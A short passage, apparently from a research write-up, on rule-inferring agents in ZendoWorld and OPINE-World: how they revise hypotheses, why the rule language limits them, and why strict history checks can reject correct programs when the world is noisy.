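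When the true program isn't among their hypotheses, the agents mainly respond by rewriting those hypotheses. This works only if the new program can express what was missing. In ZendoWorld, the strongest agent had the designers' language for rules and won 95.5 per cent of the games. It failed only on the game whose rule that language couldn't express. OPINE-World can use its counts to detect that some distinction is missing, provided the world is deterministic. In a noisy world, mixed results may be due to chance, and a strict check against the history can reject even a correct program. If one outcome in a hundred departs from the rule at random, a correct program has only an 8 per cent chance of passing 250 checks.
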